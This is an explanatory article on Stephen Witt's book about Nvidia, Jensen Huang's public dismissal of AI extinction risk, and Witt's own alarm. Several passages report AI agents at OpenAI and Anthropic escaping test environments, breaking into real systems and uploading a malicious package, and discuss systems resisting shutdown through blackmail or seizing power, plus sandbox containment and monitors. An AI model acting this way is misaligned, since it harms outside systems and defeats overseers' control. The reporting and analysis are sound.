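# Stephen Witt on Nvidia, Jensen Huang's dismissal of AI risk, and Witt's own alarm

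## Who is Stephen Witt, and how did he come to question Jensen Huang about AI risk?

Stephen Witt is an American journalist best known for *The Thinking Machine* (2025), a history of Nvidia and its co-founder, Jensen Huang. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI systems run on. Huang ran the company from 1993 until November 2026, when it announced his resignation. While reporting on Nvidia, Witt repeatedly asked Huang whether AI might turn out badly for people. Huang thought the question was ridiculous, but Witt has kept raising it in print and on the air.

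Penguin Random House (2025) published the book on April 8, 2025. That December it won the £30,000 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award. Schroders (2025), the investment firm that co-sponsors the prize, called the book a timely account of Nvidia's rise. In Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2025), Financial Times editor Roula Khalaf praised Witt's treatment of Huang's motivation. So readers have mostly bought the book as a business story, which it mostly is. Witt's confrontation with Huang over AI's dangers comes at the end, in their last interview.

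Witt took a degree in mathematics and spent six years at hedge funds before going to journalism school, according to his biography at Penguin. His first book, *How Music Got Free* (2015), was a history of the MP3 and music piracy, and it was a finalist for the same business book prize under an earlier sponsor. He told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, that the MP3's inventors, like Nvidia, worked for years on something no market would reward. After the book's success, he wrote for The New Yorker for a while. He then had five years of writer's block in which he produced almost nothing, he said on the Modern CTO podcast episode *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company*.

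Witt had encountered AI twice by then. As a young man he interned at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, and applied to join its AI group, which was trying to get computers to reason with explicit logical rules. The lab turned him down and assigned him to automatic differentiation, a method for calculating how much each number in a program affects the result. He decided this was too far from AI and quit the field. He now tells this as a joke on himself, because the logic work led nowhere and engineers today train AI with automatic differentiation. Then in the mid-2000s, a friend who hoped to play backgammon professionally showed him the program he practiced with, which was a neural network, a program loosely modeled on brain cells that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Witt had thought neural networks were a dead technology, but this one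 played excellent backgammon.

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, finally got Witt's attention. His first fear about the technology was that it would end his career. He told Modern CTO that he thought it wrote better than he did and that nobody would ever employ him again, so he started writing about AI as a hedge.

### How a maker of game chips came to supply AI

Once Witt asked what had made ChatGPT possible, half the answer was software and the other half was Nvidia.

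Huang and two engineers, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, founded the company to make chips that draw three-dimensional scenes for video games. Their first chip flopped and they nearly went bankrupt twice. Huang likes to say that there was no market for the product at the time. Witt corrected this on the economics podcast EconTalk (2026): thirty or forty companies were chasing the same customers, and Nvidia was close to last among them. (He added that the details of Huang's anecdotes tend to move around.)

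A game has to work out the color of every point on the screen many times a second, and since most of those points don't depend on one another, a chip can calculate many of them at once. That is the job of a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia introduced under that name in 1999. A computer's ordinary processor is built for long chains of instructions, where each step depends on the one before. Witt estimated on EconTalk that about 3 percent of a classic Intel processor is active at each tick of the clock, compared with 30 or 40 percent of an Nvidia chip. But GPUs are much harder to program, because someone has to divide the problem into pieces that can run side by side.

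In the early 2000s, some physicists and medical-imaging researchers thought this was worth the trouble and began hacking the graphics software to get at the circuits underneath. Huang noticed and had his engineers build CUDA, a software platform that lets researchers program a GPU directly. Nvidia gave CUDA away, but it worked only with Nvidia's chips, so a laboratory that had learned it was likely to keep buying them. Witt says the company intended this.

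For about ten years it looked like a mistake. Witt says Nvidia spent a billion dollars a year or more on research for very few customers. One early medical-imaging machine cost a couple of million dollars to build and had two users. Gamers paid for the research through the price of their cards, and Nvidia's stock made no real gains between 2001 and about 2012.

The customers who changed that were neural-network researchers, who had little money. Most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, and Witt likes to cite the standard textbook from around 2011, which by his count covered them in 16 of its 1,100 pages. Established scientists could get time on a supercomputer, but neural-network researchers often couldn't, so they bought game cards, which they could afford. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Geoffrey Hinton's at the University of Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet in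 his bedroom on two Nvidia cards that cost about $500 each. AlexNet sorted photographs by what was in them.

Training a network means showing it an example, measuring how wrong its answer is, and adjusting its internal numbers so that the next answer is a little less wrong. AlexNet had about 60 million of these numbers and went through more than a million pictures many times. Nearly all of that work is simple multiplication that can be done in parallel, which game cards are built to do. Krizhevsky, Hinton and their colleague Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet in ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest. They reported that, with five guesses per picture, AlexNet failed on about 15 percent of the pictures and the runner-up on about 26 percent. The idea behind the network was decades old, but it had lacked computing power.

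Nvidia had largely ignored these researchers. After AlexNet, Huang turned the company toward them and put the profits from games into hardware for neural networks, when hardly anyone else was selling any. Five Books' *Books by Stephen Witt* describes the company as having had "a lot of luck". Witt mostly rejects that, arguing that Huang was deliberately trying to unlock some new branch of science, even if he couldn't say which. But Witt also reports that computer vision, the field AlexNet belonged to, was near the bottom of Nvidia's own list of uses for CUDA. So Huang didn't foresee the rise of AI. He had built a tool that would be valuable if any one of a long list of sciences took off, he kept paying for it when investors wanted him to stop, and he moved fast when one of those sciences did take off.

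The money came later still. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, which keeps improving as its makers give it more text and computing power. Companies began filling warehouses with GPUs. Witt told David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future* that without Nvidia, AI would be about ten years behind where it is. Nobody can check that guess, but if it is even half right, Huang did as much as any scientist to bring on the systems that people began to fear in 2023, so his view of that fear matters.

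### What people were afraid of

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. The usual argument for taking existential risk seriously is that a weak misaligned system is only a nuisance, because somebody notices and switches it off, but a superintelligent one might anticipate this and prevent it. People who reject the argument usually doubt that anyone will build such a system soon, or that a machine would have aims of its own.

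AI risk stopped being a niche topic in 2023, largely because leading figures in the field took it up. In March, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton for work on neural networks, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Hinton, whose laboratory had produced AlexNet, left Google so that he could talk freely about the danger. That month both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

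Many informed people did not share these fears. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, called them absurd. The investor Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that AI would save the world. Huang was dismissive too. Witt told Remnick that Hinton, the godfather of the software, thought humanity was in trouble, while Huang, the godfather of the hardware, thought Hinton was "crazy". Eleven years earlier, Hinton's lab in Toronto had trained a neural network on two Nvidia gaming cards.

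### Six interviews with Huang

Witt got access to Huang by telling The New Yorker that Huang had agreed to a profile and telling Huang that the magazine wanted one, before either was true. "I was actually lying to both sides," he said on Modern CTO, adding that he had learned the technique from a sales video for entrepreneurs.

Nvidia gave Witt an hour with Huang. To prepare, he read all of the roughly 700 New York Times articles that mentioned the company, went through old footage on YouTube, and listed every question he could find that a journalist had asked Huang, so that he wouldn't repeat one. In a 2009 Taiwanese television interview, Huang had let slip that he once nearly died in a car crash, and the host had moved on. Witt opened with the crash. Huang, who prizes preparation above most things, invited him back for a second hour. Witt eventually interviewed him six times and got access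 to friends, colleagues and executives. He had also wanted to follow Huang silently for a working day, but the company wouldn't allow it, so his firsthand knowledge of Huang comes mainly from formal conversations.

It is less clear how many other people he interviewed. Witt told Remnick that he did a couple of hundred hours of interviews. He did close to two hundred interviews according to Prometheus Root, a book-summary website, and spoke to hundreds of people according to the blurb for a podcast, The Point Blank Show (2025). Two hundred is a reasonable estimate, though all three claims may come from a single figure whose unit was changed in retelling. He then wrote the book in eight or nine months, working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. seven days a week, and needed four months off afterward.

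Witt says he raised the dangers of AI in every interview with Huang because he thought the question so important. On Modern CTO, he recalled asking roughly what the world will look like in twenty years, when robots do the physical work and AI does the mental work, and whether people will still have a place in it or just play tennis. He says he presented this to Huang as a question that stands even for someone who sees no existential risk. Hinton's question is about extinction, and answering the one about people's place in the world would not settle it. Witt tended to raise the two together, and Huang hated both.

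### What Witt was saying in 2024

Little of this became public between the profile and the book. The New Yorker published the profile, "How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering the A.I. Revolution", in late 2023, and it made Witt the person American radio shows called when Nvidia was in the news.

On March 18, 2024, Witt spoke to NPR from Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose. The member station WKMS carries the transcript as *How Nvidia dominated the AI chip market*. He sounded thrilled to be among 16,000 people in a hall full of robots and self-driving cars, and said it felt like standing ten years in the future. The host, Ari Shapiro, quoted a Wall Street analyst from the profile who called AI a war with Nvidia as its only arms dealer. Witt offered a friendlier comparison, to a man selling shovels in a gold rush. He had tried software like Omniverse, Nvidia's virtual-reality platform,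 which builds a scene from a spoken command, and said it reminded him of the opening of Genesis.

Three months later, Nvidia passed Microsoft to become the world's most valuable company, and NPR had Witt back for an interview, published by KZYX as *What does Nvidia's meteoric rise indicate about AI's potential?*. He called the company's rise unprecedented in the history of capitalism and relayed Huang's picture of a new industrial revolution, but cautioned that it would transform the economy only if Huang was right. The host, Ailsa Chang, asked whether there were any concerns, meaning a stock-market bubble. Witt replied that academic computer scientists with no stake in the company would say the same thing, and that "it's not hype."

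Witt said nothing in either interview about AI being dangerous. That is weak evidence that he wasn't worried, because the segments were short and about a company's stock, and neither host asked. In accounts from 2025 and later, Witt said he had already been pressing Huang on the subject. But anyone who knew him only from the radio in 2024 would have taken him for an enthusiast.

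## What does Huang say about the dangers of AI, and do his reasons hold?

Huang told Witt that AI only processes data and that there is nothing in it to fear. Witt got little more out of him. In their last interview, at the end of *The Thinking Machine*, Witt pressed him on whether machines would make people redundant. Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, had read the passage and said that Huang dismissed the idea "really with disgust", partly because he had heard it so many times. As Roberts retold it, Huang argued that AI is one more tool, like electricity or the printing press, and that people had predicted ruin from those too.

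In *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Witt's book, the reviewer thought Huang had said too little for anyone to infer his reasons, but guessed that he was mostly reasoning from what was good for his business. *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) is a podcast with Witt whose producers summed up Huang's position as a belief that developing superintelligence carries zero risk.

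Then Huang began to argue the point in public. By the fall of 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) was describing him as the leading opponent of doomerism, a dismissive name for the view that AI may destroy humanity. Huang says that AI is very unlikely to escape human control, that the warnings are science fiction, that pessimism does harm, and that the people who warn have something to sell. These arguments all rest on what he first told Witt, so this section starts with that claim.

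### Only processing data

Huang made his fullest case for dismissing AI risk to Ezra Klein, in a New York Times podcast published on September 23, 2026. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Huang thinks of AI as code and numbers running on a computer. When Klein described systems that work relentlessly toward a goal, Huang objected to the word "relentlessly" because persistence takes willpower, and a computer has only electrical power. He said that programmers have talked for decades about spawning processes, killing them and putting them to sleep without anyone deciding that the processes were people, and that calling a process an "agent" doesn't change what it is.

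Huang is right about the vocabulary. But the argument for existential risk requires only software that works toward a goal by routes its makers did not intend, not a machine that wants things the way people do. Huang himself described such software to Klein. An agent, he said, is software that has an objective, makes a plan and optimizes toward that objective. If people define the objective incompletely, the agent will take the most direct route it can find. This describes misalignment without the mystery, and Huang seems to think that removing the mystery also removes the danger, but a program with no will can still break things.

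During a test at OpenAI, a group of agents had already broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and which Nvidia now owns. Dina (2026) reported in *Don't ship the product* that Huang saw two engineering problems here. One was containment, which means properly isolating software under test. The other was alignment, which he described as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

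Anthropic's cases are a better test of that diagnosis. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Much of this fits Huang's account, since a correct setup would have prevented the break-ins. But Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Huang would tell a model where the limits are, but these models misjudged whether they had reached one.

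Training sets the numbers in a neural network, and researchers have to work out afterward what they do, so the word "code" also misleadingly suggests that somebody can read it. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which does this work, shifted its focus away from explaining networks completely. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

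Huang might reply that nobody understands every transistor in a modern computer either. He made this point to Klein in another context, saying that engineers cope by thinking about large systems at a higher level. But engineers design each block of a chip to do a stated job and can check that it does. Nobody can yet check a whole neural network this way.

### From "unlikely" to zero

On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, Huang treated a loss of control as extremely unlikely. When Rogan asked him about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, Huang didn't answer directly, TechSpot reported, but made it clear that he didn't believe the apocalyptic stories and expected a much gentler transition. He also said that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives.

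Nine months later, Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that the AI labs never claim the risk is zero, and that they publish risk estimates and thresholds because they are uncertain. Huang hasn't said what evidence led him to zero, and the main public evidence from those nine months was a series of break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

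Huang also chose an early date, which makes his claim easier to defend. Someone can be almost sure that the world will survive 2030 and still worry about 2040. Klein had asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10 percent chance that AI destroys society, and Klein gave no deadline for it.

None of the break-ins came anywhere near causing extinction, so they don't refute Huang on that point. But they bear on an earlier step in the argument, whether AI systems will act outside the limits their makers set. That was mostly hypothetical when Witt first put the question to Huang in 2023. Huang can still hold that no such system will ever be powerful enough to matter, or that engineers will fix the problem first. He may be right, but this is a forecast, and the break-ins make 0 percent harder to defend.

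### Is it science fiction?

In July 2026, Huang told Axios that the idea that AI would end humanity was "complete nonsense". In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict the technology over scenarios that hadn't happened. In September, he called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, presented his remarks to Klein alongside warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations.

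Huang had a point when he told Klein that a scientist's guess isn't science just because a scientist made it. Hinton's 10 percent chance of extinction is a guess by someone who knows the field well, and no experiment can produce such a number. Huang also brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon outperform them. Hospitals still need radiologists, so this is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's timing.

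But if there is no science behind 10 percent, there is none behind zero either. Without evidence for a precise number, people are uncertain and still have to decide what to do.

At a G20 event in early September, Huang said that governments should regulate actual harm and leave hypothetical harm alone, and he compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. Cars became safer partly because engineers and regulators studied crashes and changed the next model. That works as long as every accident leaves people around to learn from it. Those who fear superintelligence think the worst AI accident might leave no one, so the history of cars can't settle their disagreement with Huang.

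### Does pessimism do harm?

In January 2026, Huang said on the podcast No Priors that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with end-of-the-world stories. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has Done a Lot of* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, he complained that 90 percent of the messaging was pessimistic and scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. But he said it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. In July he went further, telling Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He also told Klein that young people who keep hearing there will be no jobs may see no reason to go to college.

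The part about students is plausible, but the part about investment is hard to square with his own figures. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he said in the Klein interview that investors had put $500 billion of venture capital into AI companies in the previous six months. So fear isn't keeping much money out of AI, if any. Some fear also draws money toward safety, because companies pay to prevent accidents they believe can happen.

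A simpler problem is that a warning can have downsides and still be true. Emptying a theater is worth the trouble if there is a fire. Huang therefore has to show that the warnings about AI are false before he can complain about their downsides, so this argument adds nothing unless his other ones succeed.

### Who is selling what?

Huang's most personal argument is about the motives of people who warn about AI. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, he said there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. In July he had suggested that some companies wanted regulation written to their advantage. He told CBS that people who build AI while predicting it will end the world must have "ulterior reasons", though he didn't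 know what they were.

This suspicion has some basis. OpenAI and Anthropic could gain from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Both companies, along with Google and xAI, also face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. But commercial motives don't explain every warning. Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off much of that month's alarm, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

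Huang's argument applies at least as well to Huang himself, because Nvidia sells more chips the faster AI grows and the fewer restrictions governments put on it. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a real techno-optimist, which is probably right. Later in September, Nvidia released a product of its own, the Open Agent Safety Platform. One part locks AI agents into isolated environments, and another runs on separate hardware and can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the product could have stopped the Hugging Face hack. Huang's reasoning at Goldman Sachs implies that everyone should have been suspicious of this announcement, though the product may still be excellent.

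A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim about AI is true, but it does affect how much weight to give a claim made without reasons. Huang gives reasons for his remarks on containment, and people can check them regardless of what he sells. He gives hardly any for his 0 percent figure, so it matters there that he sells chips.

### Huang's best case

Huang is much more convincing when he talks about engineering than when he talks about probability. When Klein asked him what labs should do if they don't know how to align their systems, Huang said they shouldn't release the product. Klein pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken out during testing, before any release. Huang answered that the lab should find the cause and fix it, and that if labs truly can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems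 should shut* (2026) gives his reason, which is that the harm to humanity would be too great. He promised to shut Nvidia too if it ever lost control of its technology.

That is stricter than what most AI companies propose for themselves. Huang also supports outside safety auditors. He says Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20 percent into the design itself. He estimates that most AI labs do roughly the reverse, and he thinks they should switch. He expects the computing used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold, which would also increase chip sales. People who disagree with everything else he says about AI could still support most of these proposals.

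Huang seems to have consistently held two views, that disaster won't happen and that anyone who sees it coming must stop. Dina thought he had hardened his position within a few weeks, from advising companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control to telling CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can. Dina somewhat overstated the change, because Huang also told CBS that the industry shouldn't go "faster than we should", and four days after Dina's article he was talking about closing labs.

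The problem is who decides when to stop. More than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter saying that competition keeps any one company from slowing down on its own. Huang rejects this, telling Klein that "these are companies with agency" and that a carmaker that knows its new car is unsafe can choose not to sell it. He thinks existing liability law is enough to punish companies that sell unsafe products.

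But a carmaker can prevent the harm from a dangerous car by holding it back. If one AI lab stops and its rivals go on, the danger remains and the lab loses its customers. A court can hold a company liable for a hacked website, but no company could pay for the sort of catastrophe Hinton has in mind, and there might be no court left to make it pay. This is why the letter's signers want coordination. Huang said he had never before heard chief executives ask for relief from antitrust law so that they could pace themselves, but that doesn't really answer them.

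A supplier can also influence how AI develops. Search Engine's *One man could slow down AI. He won’t. Why?* (2026), a podcast episode that draws on Witt's book, describes Huang as arguably the one person who could slow the AI race.

### A human in the loop

In a 2023 interview, Huang proposed a rule that would have limited the labs much more. "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop," he said, meaning that a person should have to supervise or approve what a system learns. The LessWrong reviewer found this the most hopeful thing Huang had said. The reviewer thought that either enforcing the rule would keep people safe, or Huang would find that it couldn't be enforced and would back one that could.

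In 2026, Klein asked Huang about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Huang said computing has always worked this way, because software helps design computers, which run the software that helps design the next ones. An agent now does a task, reviews how it went and stores what worked, and a company can train its next model on the result. Huang accepted that the loop was getting faster, but his safeguard was a release process, since no business wants the software it depends on to change by itself at any moment. According to 董, he also said that Nvidia's computing power would never go to systems that people had no part in evaluating.

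In 2023 Huang wanted humans to oversee what AI systems learned, but by 2026 he was asking only that people evaluate a system before its release. The later safeguard is easier to enforce, because an auditor can inspect a release but can't watch every step of training. It is also weaker, because a system can get out before anyone decides to release it, as OpenAI's agents did. Nvidia's customers also run its chips in their own data centers, so it isn't clear how Nvidia would know which systems people had evaluated.

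### The president's ear

Huang's opinions have more influence than most because President Trump listens to him. The day the Klein interview came out, Witt discussed on NPR's *All Things Considered* how their relationship could shape the future of AI. The summary, *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump* (Donevan, Ermyas and Summers, 2026), describes Huang as a relentless optimist whom the president listens to.

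Witt had said on EconTalk that March that he thinks Huang treats Trump as an engineering problem. Huang tries an input, watches the result, and adjusts until he gets what he wants. Witt's book had said that Huang had no history in politics, but Huang befriended Trump just afterward. By Witt's count, the two men had appeared together in public seven times in a year. Huang had got looser limits on chip sales to China, no tariffs on Taiwanese products, and visas for his engineers, all of which Witt thought went against Trump's instincts.

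That is Witt's interpretation, and he wasn't present. Axios said only that the relationship had coincided with Nvidia's policy wins. But Trump and Huang are plainly close. Huang said Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*).

Trump has gone further than Huang in dismissing AI risk. He phoned while Huang was onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, to say that the fear of AI was a hoax. Huang said that apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science, but he didn't repeat the word "hoax". Trump also posted the claim in September, in capital letters.

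## What does Witt fear, and did he change his mind?

In *The Thinking Machine*, Witt calls the fear of AI "The Fear". *Book review* quotes a passage in which he writes that the end of his profession seemed to be approaching, and the end of reality, and then adds, "It seemed to me that the end of consciousness was approaching."

The end of his profession is a worry about jobs. The end of reality presumably means fake video and audio so good that nobody can trust a recording. The end of consciousness is harder to interpret, but Witt may mean human extinction, or a world where machines do the thinking and human minds no longer matter much. He tends to treat these problems as one, though they have different causes and would need different remedies.

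Reviewers disagree about when Witt developed The Fear. John Hawkins of the University of Canberra, in a review that Stuff republished, says it was a motive for writing the book and that Witt still seems to have it at the end, despite Huang's assurances. PrometheusRoot's *Thinking Machine*, an anonymous summary, places its onset in the final section. Hawkins is probably right, since Witt says he took up AI because ChatGPT scared him and that he pressed Huang about the dangers in every interview. The summary may place it later because readers don't encounter The Fear until late in the book. The publisher did advertise the danger, with a blurb for *The Thinking Machine* that promised an "awesome and terrifying AI future".

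### What he told David Remnick

In April 2025, the week the book came out, Remnick asked Witt on WNYC Studios' program which jobs robots would eliminate besides housework. "All of them," Witt said. He couldn't imagine what people would do instead, though he thought live theater might do well.

Witt also told Remnick that he had tried to draw Huang out on the subject by playing him a 1964 clip of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicting that machines would one day outthink people. Witt later said on a podcast episode, TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), that other people at Nvidia had welled up at the clip and given beautiful speeches about the future. Huang screamed at him and said that the clip was stupid, that he had never read Clarke and that Witt was wasting his time. But Clarke was optimistic about the machines, as Witt pointed out to Remnick, so Huang lost his temper over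 speculation in general, and the outburst is poor evidence of what he thinks about danger.

Remnick then asked whether Huang had convinced him, and Witt answered "Yes" and went straight into the story of the screaming. He almost certainly didn't mean the "Yes" literally, which would imply that he agreed with Huang in April and had changed his mind by October. His book, which came out that week, ended with The Fear, and a moment after his answer he explained that he had kept asking Huang because the question was so important.

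Witt's own career is so far a weak example of the job losses he predicts. In 2025, three years after he decided that nobody would ever employ him again, he had plenty of work. He told Remnick that he had given an AI five or six paragraphs of his prose and asked for the next one, and the result sounded like Wikipedia. In November he told TechStuff that AI saved him a great deal of time on fact-checking, and that he worried it was making him dumber. He was using the 2025 models, which were much weaker than today's.

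He has said much less about the end of reality. He told Remnick that Huang expects AI to alter almost everything people see on a screen within five years, but his example was software that touches up a tired face on a call. By that fall, people were using AI for worse distortions. A Fox News columnist described realistic AI videos of dead celebrities, including fake police footage of Whitney Houston. The columnist could still tell they were fake, but only because the scenes made no sense.

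### The prompt

On October 10, 2025, the New York Times published Witt's guest essay, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. Witt explained on TechStuff that the prompt in the title, an instruction typed to an AI system, tells the system to do anything it can to avoid being turned off, as its only goal. A system that can act in the world might respond by securing its own power supply, blackmailing people, or attacking anyone who tried to switch it off. Witt thought the right training could prevent this, but that it was hard to know whether a system had received it.

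His argument, as he explained it there, runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems have abilities that their makers discover only by trying them out.
2. Companies plan to give these systems control over things in the real world.
3. Safety training makes a dangerous ability hard to reach but leaves it inside the system, and developers work with early versions that will do whatever they ask.
4. The labs are racing each other and the United States is racing China, with practically no regulation.
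5. So somebody may one day give a capable system an instruction, out of malice or by mistake, that ends in catastrophe.

Witt supported the first step with a story from the man who launched ChatGPT as a product. The first place to send it a lot of visitors was a Japanese message board on Reddit, which surprised OpenAI because it had no idea that ChatGPT could speak Japanese. The worry is that a company that missed this could also miss a dangerous ability. But OpenAI wasn't looking for Japanese, and labs now look hard for dangerous abilities before a release. That makes them less likely to be surprised by one, though they can still miss something they didn't think to test.

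Witt's argument supports the "could" in his title, but it doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is, and he was open about how little anyone knows. He wrote that physicists concluded within months of discovering fission that it could make a bomb, whereas with AI "half the field can't agree on what risks are real". This slightly overstates how sure the physicists were, since Niels Bohr doubted in 1939 that anyone could separate enough of the right uranium to build one. But the physicists had a theory they could calculate from. AI researchers have nothing comparable, so they would probably disagree about the danger whether or not it was real.

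### Who makes the pathogen?

Fox News singled out the essay's passage on Yoshua Bengio, who told Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen, some sort of super-coronavirus, to eliminate humanity. He thought no other danger came close in scale. Witt contrasted this with the view of Meta's AI chief, who expects a new era of prosperity, but Fox News guessed that readers would remember Bengio.

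Bengio's nightmare is an AI that itself tries to get rid of people. On TechStuff, Witt described an apocalyptic-minded person who gets hold of a powerful system and asks it for a virus. This requires only an obedient system and a murderous user, whereas Bengio's scenario requires a badly misaligned system that can carry out a long plan against human opposition. Teaching AI to follow its user's wishes more faithfully would make the danger Witt describes worse.

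Industry leaders mostly worry about people who would use AI to kill. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that its journalists ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that nearly all of them name a killer pathogen that AI helps somebody create. Axios called this plausible but not likely. An informal poll of executives can't measure a risk, but this one gives some reason to doubt Huang's suspicion that the warnings are a way to drum up business. People don't usually advertise in private, although a remark to a reporter is only partly private.

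Successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term survival, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". The few who want to carry out an attack rarely have the expertise. AI could supply it, so the low rate of past attacks is only partly reassuring.

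There is some evidence that chatbots already reveal too much. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had with chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three gave him information that could help someone do serious harm, and he considered some of it too dangerous to share. But Esvelt is an expert who knew what to ask and could judge the answers. A beginner would lack that expertise and would also have to do difficult laboratory work by hand. Esvelt's conversations are good evidence that the companies' filters let dangerous information through, but not of how much it would help a beginner, which is what matters for Witt's scenario.

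Witt also worried that people could bypass a model's filters entirely. He told TechStuff he could imagine something like a lab leak, in which somebody gets access to a model before its developers have finished the safety training. He said that a trained network would fit on a drive the size of a candy bar, and that data center operators hire elaborate security because they fear a foreign government will steal one. Someone who stole a finished model could take their time trying to remove its safeguards.

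### A machine that won't switch off

The other catastrophe Witt fears is the one in his title, a system that fights being turned off. He told TechStuff he was most afraid that somebody would accidentally give a machine a survival instinct. He added that machines don't have one the way people do, since they didn't evolve through hundreds of millions of years of killing or being killed, and have no children to protect.

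This makes the risk sound more exotic than it is. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that Witt likes to mock for its 16 pages on neural networks, has pointed out that a robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. Any machine with an unfinished task therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 fit this explanation, because they were pursuing the goal of a security test, not their own survival. Witt was right to expect AI systems to cross lines their makers cared about, but the cause was more ordinary than the one he was looking for.

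Witt was gloomiest about the race. When the host of TechStuff asked whether he had heard of any safety measure that gave him comfort, he said no. He thought nobody could slow down and that people would wake up only after "some kind of big accident". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power that AI is about to give it. But Witt's prediction looks too bleak so far. By the fall of 2026, lab employees had signed their letter about competition, and plaintiffs were suing over an agreement to slow down. That much attention came only after break-ins, but these were far less serious than the disaster he had in mind.

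### Economics or biology

In March 2026, at the end of Witt's EconTalk interview, Russ Roberts asked him about AI's risks, and Witt offered two views of them, a new framing for him. The economic view treats AI as one more tool, and on that view "things look great", because better tools make people richer and healthier. The biological view is more worrying, because new kinds of organism have repeatedly wiped out what was there before them. Algae filled the air with oxygen about two billion years ago and killed almost everything alive. Big cats crossed the land bridge from Asia and preyed on animals across North America, and humans later killed off many of the large animals that remained.

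Witt said Huang sees AI as a tool, while some of the other pioneers he had interviewed see something more like a biological revolution. He didn't choose between these views, saying the answer would depend on whether these systems can become self-perpetuating organisms "with their own will and their own desire to survive".

This argument is weaker than the one in the essay. Organisms spread because they reproduce and compete, and Witt himself had told TechStuff that neural networks don't have that history. Unlike the essay's argument, this one also depends entirely on whether machines have a will, the question Huang is most comfortable with.

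### Did he change his mind?

The dates suggest that Witt's essay did not mark a change of mind, though he had marveled at robots on the radio in 2024. Bengio told him about the sleepless nights that same year, and by his own account Witt was already pressing Huang. On the radio, he had just answered the hosts' questions.

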